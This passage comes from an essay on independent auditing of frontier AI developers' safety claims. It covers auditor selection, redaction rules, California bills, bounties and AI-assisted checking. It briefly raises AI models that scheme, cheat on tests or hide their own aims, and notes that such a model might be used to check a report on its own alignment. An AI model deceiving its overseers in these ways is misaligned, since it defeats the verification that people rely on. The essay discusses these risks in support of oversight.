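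They recommend the first level, which they call the peak of current practice, as a minimum for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, so no audit published so far can do so. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

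In September, more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They call for every frontier developer to admit several evaluation organisations and give them the same access as the senior staff who do comparable work.

Neither proposal goes as far as Gujarat in taking the choice of evaluator away from the company. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between a developer and an auditor. They also call for urgent study of other ways to pay auditors. The Forum's signatories would exclude evaluators that a developer owns or governs, or that do other significant business with it. A developer could still pay an evaluator, as long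 as the payment didn't depend on the findings. The signatories also want assurance that evaluators wouldn't lose their funding over an unflattering report, and reasonable protection for them from lawsuits meant to punish them.

Evaluators can adopt some rules themselves. Apollo Research, for example, keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of its evaluation of that company. But this doesn't stop the company from choosing a less scrupulous evaluator.

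The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members build frontier models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes a looser arrangement, in which developers bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A developer knows a lot about when a test will be informative, but the arrangement also lets it decide when an outsider may look and how closely.

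California has begun to set rules for who is qualified to check AI systems. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two bills in September. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. The other creates a state register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. A register can keep out unqualified auditors, but a developer could still choose the most lenient auditor on it.

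### What may the company remove, and who has to respond?

Brundage and colleagues would let companies and auditors publish redacted or summarised reports, while the company's board, executives and sometimes regulators would see the full text. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum letter is stricter about redaction. Companies would have a limited time to redact, and could do so only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

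Even the Forum's conditions might not have changed METR's heavily redacted November report much, because Anthropic could probably still have removed the evidence to protect its intellectual property. The conditions would be more useful against redactions that only spare a company embarrassment.

They don't require a company to respond to the findings, although evaluators could go straight to its board. Brundage and colleagues suggest pressuring companies indirectly. If governments bought AI only from companies with a suitable audit, a developer could lose a contract over a bad report, much as sellers in Schwartz and Wilde's theory fear losing informed buyers.

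The Assure Act, a bill introduced in California on December 7, would put outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials stop the training of a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, adds that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, the stage at which the attack on Hugging Face happened.

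An emergency power would do little about Tern. Larkfield's 98 percent figure is misleading, but no official would halt a training run over it. Most of what auditors find will probably be of this kind. Dealing with such problems would also require a lesser power, such as setting a deadline for the company to correct the claim or explain publicly why it won't.

California's legislators may well change or reject the bill, but enforcement has become more serious since the summer. In November, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of losing control of models it was developing and failing to disclose this promptly, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026).

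### Checking one claim at a time

Even a fully independent evaluator has to decide what to examine. Apollo Research argues that third parties should either assess the training that led to a model or verify the developer's own safety claims. An assessment of training would cover saved copies of the model from different stages, the tasks and rewards that shaped it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo thinks this would detect scheming better than tests of the finished model. It plans to sell or provide such assessments, so it isn't a neutral judge of their value.

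A review is easier to interpret if the reviewer assesses each claim separately than if she gives only an overall verdict that the risk is low. Anthropic's August risk report already rests on eight numbered claims. For each one, a reviewer could say whether the evidence supports it, whether she saw that evidence herself, and whether the public can see it. If Anthropic then redacted the evidence for the second claim, readers would know which conclusion they were taking on trust.

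The disadvantage is that the developer writes the list. If Larkfield makes no claim about business customers, an evaluator who checks every claim may never test the direct connection. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to set their own criteria and widen an audit in response to what they find.

Choosing which results to repeat can cause a similar problem. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors usually repeat tests whose results are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. This saves money, but Larkfield's 98 percent would be unsurprising and far from any threshold, so assessors might never repeat that test. Random selection, as in Gujarat, would sometimes include it.

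### Listing every change to a promise

Verifiers can do some checks without any special access if they have a complete record. In May 2025, Greenblatt (2025) pointed out in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirements for AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards for more dangerous models. About a week later, the company announced it had activated those safeguards. Readers who saw only the announcement would have assumed Anthropic had met the original standard.

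A small group of verifiers would be more reliable if developers had to list every change to their safety frameworks. With each revision, a developer would publish a marked-up copy, keep the old versions online, and state whether each material change made a commitment stronger or weaker. California already requires companies to justify changes to their frameworks, and a full list would let readers check whether the justification covers every change.

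This is probably the easiest remedy, since the developer has both versions and software can compare them in seconds. The marked-up copy is the most important part because it can show changes missing from a company's own list, as Zhu found. The labels would take more work. A company might label a weaker promise a clarification, but outsiders could compare the versions and object within the day.

Readers can still miss an important change in a long list. A duty to list changes might also encourage developers to write vaguer promises, which they could reinterpret without changing the text. Such a list would not have settled OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about what a sentence meant.

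### Paying people who find problems

Someone who finds a flaw in a company's accounts can profit by betting against its shares, but someone who finds a flaw in a system card rarely has a similar way to profit. Rewards for finding flaws could partly make up for this.

Awards for whistleblowers have the better record. In the fraud study by Dyck and colleagues, employees exposed a much larger share of cases in healthcare, where they could often claim part of the money the government recovered. SB 53's penalties are too small for such awards to work the same way. If an engineer at Larkfield received 30 percent of the maximum penalty for one violation, she would get $300,000. That may be less than a year's pay at a frontier developer, and she might never work at another one. A large enough reward would require much larger penalties or a separate fund.

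Awards can cause trouble too. An employee who expects a share of the penalty may wait for a small problem to grow before reporting it, and the promise of money will attract false accusations. The state would need staff who understand the technology to investigate them all.

A bounty pays outsiders for each error they prove. Suppose that a card contains one serious flaw, that a careful reader has a 30 percent chance of finding it, and that a proper reading costs her $3,000 worth of time. A fund offers $20,000 to whoever reports the flaw first. If n equally good readers compete, each can expect to earn

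20,000 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) / n

With five readers, each can expect to earn about $3,330, which is more than it costs to read the card. A sixth reader would lower that to about $2,940, less than the cost, so the bounty supports five. Together they have an 83 percent chance of finding the flaw. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a modest fund could pay for a useful amount of checking.

The calculation assumes that readers know there is a flaw. If only one card in four had a flaw, the bounty would have to be four times as large to attract the same five readers. Careful developers would therefore get less scrutiny and might become careless, much as Grossman and Stiglitz's traders stop buying information when prices already reflect it. Paying some readers a flat fee for a thorough check, whatever they find, avoids this.

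Somebody must also decide what counts as an error. A developer that ran its own bounty would be judging complaints against itself, and even a neutral judge would find it hard to rule on a claim that a conclusion lacks support. AI models make it easy to submit hundreds of plausible complaints, so the fund might have to charge a deposit and refund it only for serious ones. Bounties also can't help outsiders find a problem that leaves no public evidence, though a whistleblower may already know about it.

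### What AI models can check

AI models can already do much of the tedious work that human readers skip. They can compare every version of a framework, check that the figures in a summary match those in the tables, and search thousands of transcripts for signs that a model cheated. Stein-Perlman remembered that Anthropic had once doubted a biology test it later relied on. A model given all the earlier cards could check each new one for such omissions.

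Models could also summarise or analyse information that a company considers too sensitive to share directly, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. In Larkfield's case, a model could process the test logs inside the company and show an auditor only whether the tests used a filter. The auditor would then have to trust the model and be sure that Larkfield hadn't altered the logs. Their proposal also includes automated monitoring of products after release. A program could send Tern the same requests every day and notify the auditor when Tern's behaviour changed.

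Mathematics shows what checking looks like under ideal conditions. A person or an AI model can write a proof in a formal language, and a separate program then accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. Checking is therefore routine even when the proof was very hard to find, and readers don't have to trust whoever wrote it. People still need to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what mathematicians intend, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

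No program can do this for the claim that Tern is safe to release. People would first have to agree on what "safe" means, and much of the evidence would come from tests that may not resemble real use. A model can flag a conclusion that doesn't follow from those tests, but the developer can disagree, and there are no fixed rules for settling the dispute. Unlike a theorem, a claim about Tern can also become false when Larkfield changes a filter. Software can reliably check the arithmetic in a card, and perhaps rerun released tests, but most important disputes are about the assumptions.

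The choice of model matters too. Someone who asks Claude to check Anthropic's system card is relying on a product of the company she is checking. Anthropic may have trained the model on reasoning like that in the card, or used it to help write the card, so the model may accept an argument that a sceptical outsider wouldn't. There is also a small chance that the model has aims of its own and reasons to hide them, which would make it the worst choice for checking a report on its own alignment.

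Using models from several developers would help, though they learn from much of the same text. Verifiers can also estimate how much they have missed. If one checker finds n₁ errors, another finds n₂ and m of these are the same, the total is roughly

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

If one checker finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). The two checkers have found 16 different errors, so about four remain. This formula assumes that their findings are independent. If the checkers share blind spots, they will mostly find the same errors, and the estimated number remaining will be close to zero even if many are left.

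Planting errors is a better test of whether a checker is paying attention. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something at random to see whether the inspector reports it. A funder could put ten false statements into a private copy of a system card and count how many each person or model found. This would only cover the kinds of error that somebody had thought to plant.

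### Should reviews follow releases?

In *Attaching requirements to model releases has…* (August 2025), Greenblatt argued that other approaches seemed "importantly better" than tying requirements to releases. He made this argument even though developers already had an established practice of publishing a system card when they release a model, which makes a release a natural occasion for other requirements.

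The danger can begin before a model is released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) states that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before telling the public. A report published on release day comes too late to address risks during those weeks, and a model that the company never releases may get no report at all.

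Careful review is hard in the weeks before a launch because every day of delay is expensive, which gives staff a reason to ask for a smaller review or accept a weak argument. Setting review deadlines by the calendar instead of by launches would remove some of this pressure, because a reviewer who needed another week wouldn't delay a product.

System cards now appear faster than the few regular readers can examine them thoroughly. If a developer also published one full account of its safety practices every quarter, outside verifiers could plan for it and divide up the work. The account could cover monitoring, security and the use of unreleased models, which apply to the whole company rather than to any one product.

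Anthropic's risk reports already work somewhat like this. California may go further. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced alongside the Assure Act, would require monthly, independently verified safety reports from the five fastest-moving developers, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A month is very little time to verify anything complicated, since METR needed about eleven weeks inside Anthropic for a single question.

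The main argument for tying reviews to releases is that a regulator or board can then block a model's release until the review is finished. A quarterly report, by contrast, may arrive after millions of people have started using the model. If reviews happen every three months, a model released on a random day would wait six weeks on average for the next one. Some models would be close to replacement by the time their review was finished.

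Brundage and colleagues recommend both periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. They also want every audit to list the assumptions behind its conclusions and to expire when any of those assumptions stops being true. For example, Tern's auditors could state that their result holds only while the filter is on. If Larkfield then offered a direct connection without the filter, customers would know that the audit didn't cover it.
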